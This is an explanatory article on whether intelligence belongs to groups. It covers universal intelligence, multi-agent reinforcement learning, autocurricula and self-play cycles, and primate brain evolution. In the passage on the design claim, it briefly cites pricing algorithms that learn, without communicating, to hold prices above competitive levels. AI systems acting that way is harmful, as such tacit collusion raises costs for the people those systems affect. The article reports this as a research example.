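# Social Intelligence as a Property of Groups and Learning Populations

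## What does it mean to say that intelligence belongs to groups?

A relatively small body of work in psychology, biology and artificial intelligence (AI) holds that intelligence arises from interaction among many learners, and that some of it belongs to the group and not to any single member. Intelligence is usually attributed to one person, animal or machine. Psychologists measure it one test-taker at a time, and engineers report it one system at a time. The evidence for intelligence in groups comes from animal societies, human teams and institutions, simulated populations of learning programs and, most recently, groups of agents that run on language models.

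The phrase "social intelligence" also has an older meaning, in which it is a trait of an individual. In 1920, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike defined it as a person's ability to "understand and manage men and women, boys and girls" (quoted in Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2018, *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*). Many people still use the phrase this way. Participants in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) mostly described an AI agent's social intelligence as things the agent could do in an interaction, and two thought no AI agent could have it because it requires real feeling. The group sense is different, because an ant colony can find food without tact, and a committee of tactful people can still make bad decisions.

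### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate this in *Universal Intelligence* with a guessing game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they land, the player guesses how many will show heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is right and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, the guess is its action, the landed coins are its observation, and the winnings, either a dollar or nothing, are its reward. Everything outside the player is the environment.

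A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed. With two fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other two results a quarter of the time, so the policy "always guess one" earns 50 cents a round on average, and no policy does better. Suppose instead that each coin lands heads four times in five. Two heads then come up 64% of the time, and the best policy is to guess two. A player who does not know about the bias can discover it by trying different guesses and repeating those that earn more. This is reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that bring reward become more likely. In most problems the agent must also look ahead. Legg and Hutter give the example of a playground slide, where resting at the bottom brings a small reward at once, while climbing brings nothing now and a much larger reward one step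 later.

How the coins land does not depend on who is guessing. Computer scientists describe such a problem as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each next state is, and a rule for the reward. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) stress in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that both rules stay the same whatever policy the agent adopts.

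If a second player instead lays the coins by hand, out of sight, and keeps the dollar whenever the guess is wrong, "always guess one" soon earns nothing, because an opponent who notices it will lay two heads every time. When the guesser switches to two, the opponent switches as well. Each player's learning changes the problem the other faces, even though the rules stay the same. The guesser can now guarantee an average of at most a third of a dollar a round, by picking among the three guesses with equal probability, which would have been a poor policy against fair coins.

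In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once in a shared environment, a problem formally called a Markov game. Trivedi and colleagues use the term "endogenous non-stationarity" for the drift that occurs when other agents respond to a policy. In such a setting, how good a policy is depends on which other agents are playing.

### Intelligence as one agent's score

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would fit any machine. They collected definitions by psychologists and found one feature in practically all of them, namely that intelligence is "a property of an individual who is interacting with an external environment". Their own summary is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". They then turned the sentence into a formula:

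$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here the agent $\pi$ is just its policy, which gives a probability for each next action based on everything that has happened so far. The symbol $\mu$ stands for one environment, and $E$ for the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$ is $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$. The environment's Kolmogorov complexity, $K(\mu)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit, so an environment whose description is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. The weighted sum over all environments in $E$, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

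The formula favours agents that do well across many environments. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, does superbly in one fairly complex environment and badly almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter therefore rank it below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which action brought a reward after which observation. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. Legg and Hutter offer the formula as a definition and leave a practical test to later work.

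Other agents can appear in this sum only inside $\mu$. An opponent at chess is part of the environment "chess", and Legg and Hutter likewise treat culture as "a part of the agent's environment". The sum scores one policy at a time, using the same environments and weights for every policy. Legg and Hutter consider it a merit that the score does not depend on how other agents perform.

Trivedi and colleagues object that this way of thinking treats other agents as parts of the environment to be predicted, when they are actors whose responses change the game. The objection is partly right. Legg and Hutter's framework allows the environment to respond to the whole history of play, so an opponent who learns from the agent's past guesses is a valid $\mu$, provided that a program could simulate that opponent. The player who lays the coins by hand fits this description. But the sum does not include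 the opponent's rewards or measure whether the two players together do well or badly.

Another gap is that $E$ generally excludes environments containing a second AIXI, because AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, is not computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) addresses this by looking for a class of hypotheses wide enough to include the agents that reason with it.

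Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo met a more practical problem. If a tester generates environments at random from the formal definition, almost none of them will contain any social behaviour. Their remedy was to give each environment a number of places for agents, fill all but one with a line-up of other agents, and sum over line-ups as well as environments. Leaving aside which place the tested agent occupies, their definition comes to this:

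$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in M}w(\mu)\sum_{l}w(l)\,R(\mu[l,\pi])$$

Here $M$ is the chosen set of environments, $l$ is a line-up, the two $w$ terms are weights, and $R$ is the average reward that $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$ with those companions. The same agent may score high among capable allies and low among capable rivals. The tester has to decide how much weight to give different companions, and choosing well requires knowing how socially able they are, which is what the test is meant to measure. Although the score depends on the companions, it still describes a single agent, so it makes Thorndike's sense of social intelligence exact and extends it to machines.

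But Legg and Hutter's original formula does not require $\pi$ to be a single mind, because it places no limits on an agent's inner workings. A firm that receives letters and sends replies would qualify as an agent, however it works internally. *Socially-Minded Intelligence* (Bingley, Haslam and Wiles, 2024) applies the definition to groups to the extent that their members share higher-level goals and act in their environment as a collective. The individual definition is therefore compatible with group intelligence. To find out whether an ability belongs to the group alone, one can score the group and each member separately, then compare.

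A related dispute is about whether intelligence is one thing. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) reads Legg and Hutter's sum as assuming that performance in very different environments can be measured on a single scale. Pluralists reject that assumption. They hold that a desert ant and a human being who find their way home have solved different problems. One can accept this and still hold that the ability to navigate belongs to the individual ant.

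### The social view

Among AI researchers, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) argue most directly for a social view of intelligence, in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, which they subtitled a manifesto. They credit communities, cultures and civilisations with composing symphonies, reaching the moon and feeding billions of people. The "truly intelligent adaptive units", they write, are huge multi-agent systems that contain humans as humans contain cells. An "adaptive unit" is anything that evolves or learns, from a species to a society. They adopt this view as a perspective and do not try to prove it. Most of the paper defends a different claim, that learners who compete and cooperate keep setting one another new challenges, an "autocurriculum", while a learner on its own runs out of them.

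Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin, Leibo and colleagues (2024) develop that proposition in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*. They call the traditional view of intelligence "solipsistic", after the philosophical doctrine that only one's own mind is certain to exist. They argue that an algorithm that had absorbed all human knowledge from before the double-slit experiment, which showed that light behaves as a wave, could not have predicted the result; someone had to run the experiment. As AI systems use up existing data, the bottleneck shifts from absorbing data to generating it, and they see interacting agents as a natural source. Their support comes mostly from biology, and they concede that present multi-agent algorithms "still fail at compounding innovation", meaning that they cannot continually build new behaviours on earlier ones.

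The most sweeping claim that intelligence belongs to groups comes from three Google researchers in a short essay, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that human intelligence is "already a collective property", and that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of social unit, not from a better brain. Their best example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy as a whole. They conclude from this that the system "was functionally more intelligent than he was".

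The premise is plausible, but the example supports only a narrower conclusion, that some abilities belong to an arrangement of people and to none of the people in it. The accounts did one thing that the scribe could not do, but they could not learn a language, mend a net or talk their way out of trouble, as he could. By Legg and Hutter's standard, the grain system looks much like Deep Blue.

These ideas have a long history. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued in the 1920s and 1930s that a child's higher mental abilities appear first between people and only later within the child, so that private reasoning is internalised conversation. The American philosopher George Herbert Mead, whose lectures came out in 1934 as *Mind, Self, and Society*, held that people acquire a self by learning to adopt other people's attitudes towards them. Evans and colleagues cite him for the idea that reasoning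 is social even when a person does it alone. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, applied the social picture to the parts of a single mind. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described a mind as a crowd of simple processes, none of them intelligent, whose organisation produces intelligence. Vygotsky and Mead were explaining where an individual's mind comes from, while Minsky was addressing the separate question of how a whole can be intelligent when its parts are not.

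### Four claims

Recent writers often run several such questions together. It helps to separate four claims, because the evidence for them differs in strength.

| Claim | What it asserts | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | An individual's abilities come largely from living and learning among others. | Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, from biology; Evans and colleagues; Leibo and colleagues, with a "perhaps" |
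| Data | Interacting learners keep producing new things to learn where a lone learner runs out. | Leibo and colleagues and Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, as their main thesis |
| Group | Some abilities belong to a group and to none of its members. | Evans and colleagues, most strongly; Leibo and colleagues |
| Design | AI research should train, test and govern populations as well as single agents. | Trivedi and colleagues, as their main thesis; Evans and colleagues; more mildly Leibo and colleagues and Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues |

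The origin claim can be true where the group claim is false. A surgeon who learned her trade from other people can still set a broken leg when shipwrecked alone on an island, so her skill has a social origin but belongs entirely to her. The origin claim can also be true where the data claim is false. If the children in a village learn everything from their elders and nobody ever adds anything, each villager owes nearly all of his abilities to the others, but the village has stopped producing anything new to learn.

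Intelligence can belong to a group even when its members have never learned from one another. Suppose three programs each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote among them is right 78.4% of the time, which is more accurate than any of the three alone. In a master's thesis, *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, Halmes (2013) simulated groups of this sort to study whether a group can be significantly more intelligent than its most intelligent member, and whether it can be less intelligent.

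The claim that intelligence belongs to a group can be weaker or stronger, depending on what "belongs" means. In the weaker version, the group improves on something each member could already do to some degree, as the programs do when they vote. A stronger version concerns things that no individual could do at all, such as having a market price or a shared language. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) goes further and reserves the word "society" for large populations whose patterns cannot be reduced to their members, in the spirit of the sociologist Émile Durkheim. That definition excludes two or three agents haggling over a price. The claim in the table is more modest and easier to check, since it only requires comparing the group with its members working alone.

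Under the data claim, interaction supplies the training data, but the finished ability can still belong to a single agent. For example, a program may improve by playing against copies of itself, meeting a harder opponent at every stage, and end up as one network that plays at full strength on its own.

The design claim depends least on the others. Even if intelligence belonged wholly to individuals, AI systems would still have to work among people, institutions and other AI systems that react to them, and a test against a fixed set of problems would miss those reactions. Trivedi and colleagues argue this way, and one of their examples is pricing algorithms that each do well by their own objective while learning, without ever communicating, to keep prices above the competitive level. The design claim could also be false even if the origin, data and group claims were all true of human beings,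 because a single model might gain most of the benefit by learning from the written record of human culture, without ever living in a population. A sceptic could cite Evans and colleagues, who themselves describe language models as learning from the accumulated output of human social cognition.

The origin and group claims can conflict. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues observe that as groups form a higher-level unit, their members tend to become simpler; insects that live in colonies with specialised castes have evolved smaller brains. Engineers of robot swarms have sometimes wanted simple members too. Bingley and colleagues quote one, Altshuler, who advises designers to assume, and often even to hope for, individual agents that are "myopic, mute, senile and rather stupid". An insect colony may therefore be good evidence that a group can do what its members cannot, but also evidence against the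 idea that living in a group makes its members clever.

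## Why would an agent that learns alone stop improving?

Leibo and colleagues begin their manifesto with a game of Go for one player, who tries to surround as much territory as possible with black stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. The best plan is to lay stones all along the edge. Anyone who learns by trial and error will eventually find that plan and then have nothing left to learn. If a second player adds a white stone after each black one, the white stones get in the way and the puzzle becomes real Go, which people have studied for thousands of years without exhausting it.

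The example illustrates the data claim, that agents that learn alongside others do not run out of things to learn. But the second player makes the game far more complicated as well as making it respond to the learner. A machine that placed white stones by a fixed rule would add the complication without the response, and a patient learner could work out the best reply to it and stop. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) uses Go as its example of learning that ends, since an agent that has mastered the game has no more to do. Go is finite, so a best way to play it exists. An opponent can therefore delay the end of learning for a very long time, but the example does not establish that an opponent can prevent it.

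### Running out and getting stuck

Abel and colleagues define precisely what it means for an agent to stop learning. Take a set of fixed policies, such as every possible setting of a neural network's weights. One can describe a learning agent as switching among these policies as it gains experience. It stops learning if it eventually settles on one of them for good. A problem calls for continual learning if the best agents for it never settle. This definition does not involve other agents, and a world that kept changing for some other reason could also keep an agent learning.

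In a small world that stays the same, the designer wants the agent to settle on one way of acting. Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, keeps a table that estimates the long-run reward for each action in each state, and corrects one entry after every step. In *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) cite a proof that the table converges to the right values in a stationary world if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. According to Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, an agent that has settled repeats the same actions in the same states, so its experience contains nothing new and its learning stagnates.

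In a large world, a lone learner can also stop improving because it is stuck. Suppose a reward comes only after 20 correct moves in a row, with four moves to choose from each time. An agent that moves at random would need about a trillion attempts, on average, to see the reward once. It has plenty left to learn, but no feedback about where to start. Designers can add artificial curiosity, such as a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, but as Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out, someone must still decide in which direction the agent should explore. Other learners help much more when an agent is stuck than when it has run out of things to learn.

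### The problem problem

An agent that learns alone can become only as clever as its environments require, so it needs new ones to keep improving. By 2019, researchers had built virtual mazes, foraging grounds and tests borrowed from psychology laboratories, and their agents did well in them. But each new environment took labour comparable to designing a video game. Leibo and colleagues call this bottleneck the "problem problem". *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) also argues that handmade tasks are expensive and limit what the agent can achieve.

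Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, questioned 18 people who build or use training environments for language models. Several put the cost of a single task at $200 to $2,000. A replica of a website costs around $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack can cost around $300,000. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. That is still small next to the roughly $19 billion OpenAI was due to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. The people Barber and Denain questioned complained less about cost than about quality, because it is hard to manage and check the work of a growing number of task writers.

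Tasks also stop being useful as the model improves. The usual training methods compare better attempts at a task with worse ones, so a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes. Some of the people Barber and Denain questioned wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested discarding a task once the model passed it about 70% of the time. The builders must therefore keep supplying new tasks that the model can complete only some of the time.

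An opponent of about equal strength does this without a task writer. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain why with the Elo formula, which chess players use to turn a difference in ratings into a chance of winning:

$$P(v\text{ beats }w)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\,(f(v)-f(w))}}$$

Here $f(v)$ and $f(w)$ are the two players' ratings, and $\alpha$ sets the scale. A small gain in rating raises the chance of winning, $P$, at the rate $\alpha P(1-P)$. In an even match, that rate is $0.25\alpha$. Against an opponent whom the player already beats 99% of the time, it is $0.0099\alpha$, about 25 times smaller. The rate is equally low for a beginner who wins 1% of the time against a master. Self-play, in which an agent trains against current or past copies of itself, keeps the match close to even. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues observe that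 a novice program that trained only against a grandmaster would never win and so never receive a useful signal. Against another novice, it can find a strategy that works, and the standard of play rises from there.

This is the best-supported part of the data claim. Well-matched opponents break an impossible leap into steps that a learner can take.

### An environment made of other learners

In a Markov game, the chance of each next state depends on what everybody does. Write it as $T(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})$, where $s$ is the present state, $s'$ the next one, $a_i$ the action of agent $i$, and $a_{-i}$ the actions of all the others. Agent $i$ controls only $a_i$. The others act according to their own policies, $\pi_{-i}$, so the environment that agent $i$ faces is an average over what they might do:

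$$P_i(s'\mid s,a_i;\,\pi_{-i})=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\;T(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

$$R_i(s,a_i;\,\pi_{-i})=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\;r_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

The second line applies the same step to the agent's reward, $r_i$, that the first applies to the next state. The rules of the game, $T$ and $r_i$, stay fixed, but $P_i$ and $R_i$ depend on $\pi_{-i}$, so they generally change when any other agent learns. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the term "perspective environment" for the game as one agent experiences it.

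Hernandez-Leal and colleagues apply the same average to the agent's long-run reward. The best policy is then a best response, $BR_i(\pi_{-i})$, which depends on the other agents' policies. If those policies are fixed, the average is fixed too, and ordinary single-agent methods suffice, as they would against the machine that places white stones by rule. The convergence proof for Q-learning no longer applies if the other agents are also learning.

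The drift exists only from the point of view of an agent that doesn't know what the others are doing. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) note in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* that an observer who knew everyone's actions would face a stationary world, because $T$ alone would then determine the chances of each next state. Their training method therefore gives the component that evaluates an agent's actions access to what all the agents do, while the component that chooses the actions has only the agent's own observations.

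Matching pennies, a simpler relative of the coin-guessing game, puts numbers on this. Two players each show a coin. The first player wins a point if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. If the second player shows heads with probability $q$, the value of heads to the first player is

$$q\cdot(+1)+(1-q)\cdot(-1)=2q-1$$

and the value of tails is $1-2q$. At $q=0.8$, heads is worth $+0.6$ and tails $-0.6$, so the first player should always show heads. The second player loses by this and learns to show heads less often. Once $q$ has fallen to 0.3, heads is worth $-0.4$ and tails $+0.4$. The first player's best policy has become the worst.

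Most researchers have treated this moving target as a nuisance. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort algorithms by how they cope with it, from those that ignore the other learners to those that model the others' reasoning. Leibo and colleagues instead treat the moving target as a resource. They call any change in the relative value of an agent's policies a "challenge", and a sequence of such challenges an "autocurriculum".

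### Exploration by exploitation

A gambler in front of a row of slot machines can play the one with the best record so far or try another that might be better, but trying a worse machine costs money. Reinforcement learners face the same trade-off between exploiting what they know and exploring for something better. Leibo and colleagues argue that an agent among other learners does some exploring without deliberately giving up reward, which they call "exploration by exploitation". The agent keeps doing what has worked best until the others adapt and it stops working, and then the agent moves on to something new.

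Matching pennies shows how this can work and how it can fail. Suppose the first player learned the values $+0.6$ for heads and $-0.6$ for tails while $q$ was 0.8, and never deliberately tries the action that looks worse. When $q$ falls to 0.3, the estimate for heads drops to $-0.4$. That is still higher than the outdated $-0.6$ for tails, so the player keeps choosing heads and losing on average. Once $q$ drops below 0.2, heads looks worse than tails, so the player switches and discovers that tails is now worth more than $+0.6$. An opponent who keeps learning will push $q$ that low. If the opponent had stopped at 0.3, the first player would never have discovered that tails had become the better choice.

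Carrying out a strategy can be harder to learn than choosing one. A football team can decide in a second to attack down the left and need months to learn to do it well. Leibo and colleagues distinguish the strategic choice from the "implementation policy", the sequence of elementary actions that carries it out. When one player changes strategy, a skill that used to make no difference to the other player may now decide the result. A learner that had settled into a tolerable routine, which no small change would improve, can then improve by getting better at that skill. Leibo and colleagues expect innovation to come from this process. The same reasoning suggests that matching pennies will produce no innovation, because its players only choose between heads and tails and have no skill to acquire.

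### Rivals outside, conflict inside

A rival's change of strategy is an "exogenous" challenge, one that comes from outside the agent or group that must adapt. Leibo and colleagues also describe "endogenous" challenges, which arise from conflict among a group's own members. Herders who share a pasture each gain by grazing more animals, but all lose when the grass is gone. One herder's restraint would make no noticeable difference, so no individual invention can solve the problem. The herders need a rule that most of them follow, which makes the rule an innovation of the group.

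The rule then creates a new problem, because someone must enforce it and everyone would rather leave that work to others. If the herders hire watchmen, somebody must check that the watchmen do their job. Leibo and colleagues think that social dilemmas generally have this "no-free-lunch" property, where solving one dilemma creates another elsewhere, so a society may never run out of dilemmas to solve.

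Some models avoid the regress, for example by assuming that the group can spot and punish offenders with little effort. Leibo and colleagues reply that monitoring often takes a lot of effort, and that the communities in the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's case studies put substantial resources into making their rules work. But they also list a formal statement of the property, and experiments to test it, among their open questions, so for now it is a pattern in examples. Even an endless supply of dilemmas would not guarantee increasingly clever solutions, since a society could alternate between strict and lax enforcement forever.

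### Learning in circles

The same weakness affects competition. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates it with repeated rock-paper-scissors. If one agent starts to favour paper, the other learns to play scissors. The first then has reason to switch to rock, which makes paper attractive again. Each change is a real adaptation to the other agent's play, but the learners end up where they began. Leibo and colleagues describe this as an autocurriculum that "endlessly chases its own tail".

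The same can happen in matching pennies. At its equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy, each player shows heads half the time. According to *Global Behavior of Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Games with Memory Asymmetry* (2024), simple learners without memory circle this point and never reach it. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) likens the motion to a weight on a spring, with one player's strategy as the position and the other's as the momentum. If only one player remembers earlier moves, the strategy of the player without memory converges to showing heads half the time. Neither outcome supports the data claim, because the learners either repeat the same strategies or stop changing.

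Larger games contain cycles too. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game in a broad class of symmetric, two-player, zero-sum games is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, every agent has a rating and the higher rating wins. In the cyclic part, each agent's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses against others. Self-play relies on the transitive part, where an agent that beats its latest copy also beats all the earlier ones. Where the cyclic part dominates, an agent can improve against one opponent while getting worse against another, and never become stronger overall.

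Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, picture the two parts together as a spinning top. Height stands for skill, and width for the amount of cycling at that level of skill, so the top is widest in the middle and narrow at the tip. They prove that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, in which each beats the one before and the first beats the last. The proof uses a trick in which the players identify themselves with a code in their early stones and then play out a prearranged result. A learner could follow that cycle for longer than the age of the universe, meet a new opponent every time, and still play Go badly. The data claim therefore needs novelty that makes the learner better, not just endless novelty.

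The narrow tip, which Czarnecki and colleagues support with measurements on nine real games, explains a change of view between the two papers that argue for the data claim. Leibo and colleagues thought that self-play did seem to keep producing innovations in games as large as Go and chess. They pointed to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, which rediscovered standard corner sequences from human play and later dropped some of them for new variations. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, citing the spinning top, are less hopeful. They argue that as players in a two-player zero-sum game grow more skilled, only a small set of strategies remains worth playing, so the players run out of new ones to find. They expect innovations to compound only outside such games. Theory supports this view. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, self-play provably converges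 to an equilibrium in zero-sum games without hidden information. In other games, such as poker, it can oscillate instead.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) reports both the cycling and the drying up. The researchers used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs share the memory of a simulated computer and try to crash one another. Programs that evolved against a single fixed opponent beat or tied only 27.9% of 294 human-written programs on average. The researchers then evolved programs in rounds, each against champions of earlier rounds, and later champions did better against human-written programs they had never met. When each new program evolved against only the latest champion, many trios of champions beat one another in a rock-paper-scissors cycle. Evolving against up to ten past champions cut the number of such trios by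 77%.

Keeping a record of past opponents thus greatly reduced the cycling, but novelty still declined. The champions' behaviour changed less with each round, and separate runs became more alike in behaviour, although their code remained as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues expected part of the slowdown, because each new champion makes less difference as the set of opponents grows. They also describe the convergence between runs as weak. Because they froze every champion, only one program was adapting at any time, so the experiment is a limited test of what a population of learners could do.

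Leibo and colleagues have the same doubt. They ask whether autocurricula will generate enough variety to solve the problem problem, and answer "Perhaps not." They suggest that humans escape the cycles because they have an exceptionally long cultural memory, which would do for a society roughly what the old champions did in Core War.

### Three kinds of social structure

If competition between two players is too narrow a source of novelty, richer forms of social life might supply more. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues take three such forms from biology and consider what each could add.

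In "collective living", individuals affect one another by being close together, without needing to recognize one another. Crowding makes familiar resources less rewarding and pushes individuals towards neglected ones. Malthusian reinforcement learning imitates this by letting groups of agents grow when they succeed, so that a successful policy soon becomes crowded and less rewarding. Arms races are another pressure of this kind. These pressures make agents abandon established routines, but they often cannot produce arrangements that require cooperation, and most models of this kind still end in a fixed equilibrium or a cycle.

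Once individuals recognise one another, they can form "social relationships". They then benefit from returning favours, which gives others a reason to cheat them. Detecting cheats becomes useful, and so does evading detection. Individuals can also learn by copying successful companions, but copying only spreads behaviour that someone already shows. Where innovation takes a lot of effort, copying may even replace it, leaving less and less worth copying.

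The third structure comes from "major transitions" in evolution, in which separate units combine into a larger one, as cells did when they formed animals. The larger unit can shape what its members experience. For example, a group can be caught in a bad equilibrium, where anyone who changes alone loses but everyone would gain by changing together. A higher-level unit can give each member a simple choice in which cooperation is better, so that they all shift at once. But the simpler members of such a unit, though easier to control, probably produce less that is new. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues make an exception for human culture, in which language coordinates whole societies while people remain capable individuals who move between groups.

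They concede that multi-agent algorithms still failed at compounding innovation, and they describe each of these mechanisms as only a partial success in artificial systems. They conjecture that a system combining all of them is more likely to succeed, with some parts emerging from learning and others built in by engineers. This is plausible, but the failure of each mechanism alone is not evidence that the combination would work. The evidence for the combination is the cultural evolution that produced the training data for today's most capable models, the one case where, on their account, it has already worked.

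## What do animals and human groups show?

Biologists and psychologists asked whether social life makes individuals intelligent long before AI researchers did. In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) asked why apes can solve laboratory puzzles much harder than any practical problem they seem to meet in the wild. He had spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains, where food was plentiful and the animals did little but eat, sleep and play. Even when chimpanzees fish termites out of a mound, they rely more on knowledge than on reasoning. When a researcher named Teleki tried it, he could not work out beforehand which probe to use or how to twiddle it, and he learned best by copying an experienced chimpanzee.

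Humphrey's answer was that the hard problems come from dealing with other apes. A primate group protects its young and gives them elders to learn from, so every member gains by keeping the group together. Each also gains by outmanoeuvring the others, who change their tactics in reply. An inherited trait that helps an animal outwit its companions will spread, so later generations face cleverer companions. Humphrey called this a "ratchet", and Leibo and colleagues cite it as an autocurriculum in human evolution. He expected the ratchet to stop when settling a social argument took more time than the animals could spare from finding food.

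This is an evolutionary form of the origin claim because it concerns the brain an animal inherits. An ape raised alone would still have the brain its ancestors' social life shaped, so the ratchet could be real even if apes learned little from one another.

### Do sociable species have bigger brains?

Dunbar (1998), in *The Social Brain Hypothesis*, looked for evidence of such a process in living primates. A human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, so a species should evolve a large brain only if it brings a large benefit. If the benefit is social, species that live in larger groups should have larger brains. If the benefit is in finding food, we should instead find larger brains in species that eat more fruit, range over more land, or have to crack, peel or dig for their food.

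Dunbar divided the volume of the neocortex, the part of the brain most associated with reasoning, by that of the rest of the brain. In monkeys and apes, this ratio rose with group size but was unrelated to any of the ecological measures. Related species resemble one another by descent, so his 24 species were not 24 independent tests, but the link with group size remained when he allowed for ancestry. The link depended more on how he measured the brain. When he put nine measures into a stepwise regression, which keeps only the predictors that improve the fit, only the neocortex ratio remained.

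DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, came to the opposite conclusion. They compared more than 140 species, over three times as many as earlier studies, according to the New York University summary *Why are primates big-brained?* (2017). Diet predicted whole-brain size, adjusted for body size and ancestry, but group size, social system and mating system did not. Fruit eaters had markedly larger brains than leaf eaters, perhaps because fruit is scattered and often hard to get at, or because it supplies the energy a large brain needs.

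DeCasien recounts in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* that the work began with two contradictory findings. One earlier study had found the largest brains in monogamous primates, and another had found them in species where several males and several females live and mate together. Both studies presented their result as support for the social brain hypothesis, so the hypothesis needed a much clearer definition of a complex society.

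Correlations also leave open whether large groups favour big brains or big brains make large groups possible. *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) addresses this question with a model based on the energy costs of growing a brain. A female in the model divides her energy among her brain, the rest of her body and reproduction. Her brain gives her skills that bring in more energy. She may face nature alone, face nature with a partner, compete against another individual, or join a partner to compete against another pair. The researchers tried different mixtures of these four challenges. In the mixture that best reproduced human brain and body size, individuals faced nature alone 60% of the time, cooperated against nature 30% of the time and competed as groups 10% of the time. Competition between individuals, which drives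 Humphrey's ratchet, was almost absent.

More cooperation made brains smaller in the model, because relying on a partner's skill takes less energy than developing one's own. Competition sometimes stopped brain growth. Energy became so hard to win against large-brained rivals that individuals did better to reproduce early than to grow a bigger brain. An arms race can therefore end in collapse instead of endless improvement, which also matters for the claim about data.

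The model is weaker evidence against the social view than its headline numbers suggest. It counts only the energy that skills bring in and leaves out other rewards of social skill, such as allies and mates. González-Forero and Gardner call their analysis an illustrative starting point. They also found that human-sized brains evolved only if the young kept getting substantially better at obtaining energy as they learned. They suggest that culture made this possible by giving each child a large pool of other people's skills to learn from. If so, people met ecological challenges with skills they learned socially.

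Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, compiled 44 published analyses of primate brains. All six tests that used the neocortex ratio found a link with sociality, but only 7 of the 15 that used brain size relative to body size did. The pattern was reversed for diet, where six of seven studies linked leaf eating to a small brain for the body's size, but only one of five found a link between ecology and the neocortex ratio. Shultz and Dunbar conclude that relative brain size mostly reflects how large a brain a species has the resources to grow, while the neocortex reflects what its brain can do. They warn that unreported negative results and overlapping data may have inflated the agreement between studies.

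*Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) found a role for both factors using a different statistical method. Most earlier comparisons assumed that a species' brain adjusts at once when its way of life changes, but this one allowed for a delay. Across 128 species, diet, mating system and group size together explained 31% of the variation in brain size that remained after accounting for body size. Brains tended to grow faster in lineages with more complex mating systems and more slowly in lineages that began eating leaves. Group size, however, had a slightly negative effect. Doubling it would shrink the brain by 2.7% over the 73 million years of the family tree. This result fits poorly with Dunbar's use of group size as his main measure of social complexity, although the negative effect seems to come entirely from lemurs and their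 relatives.

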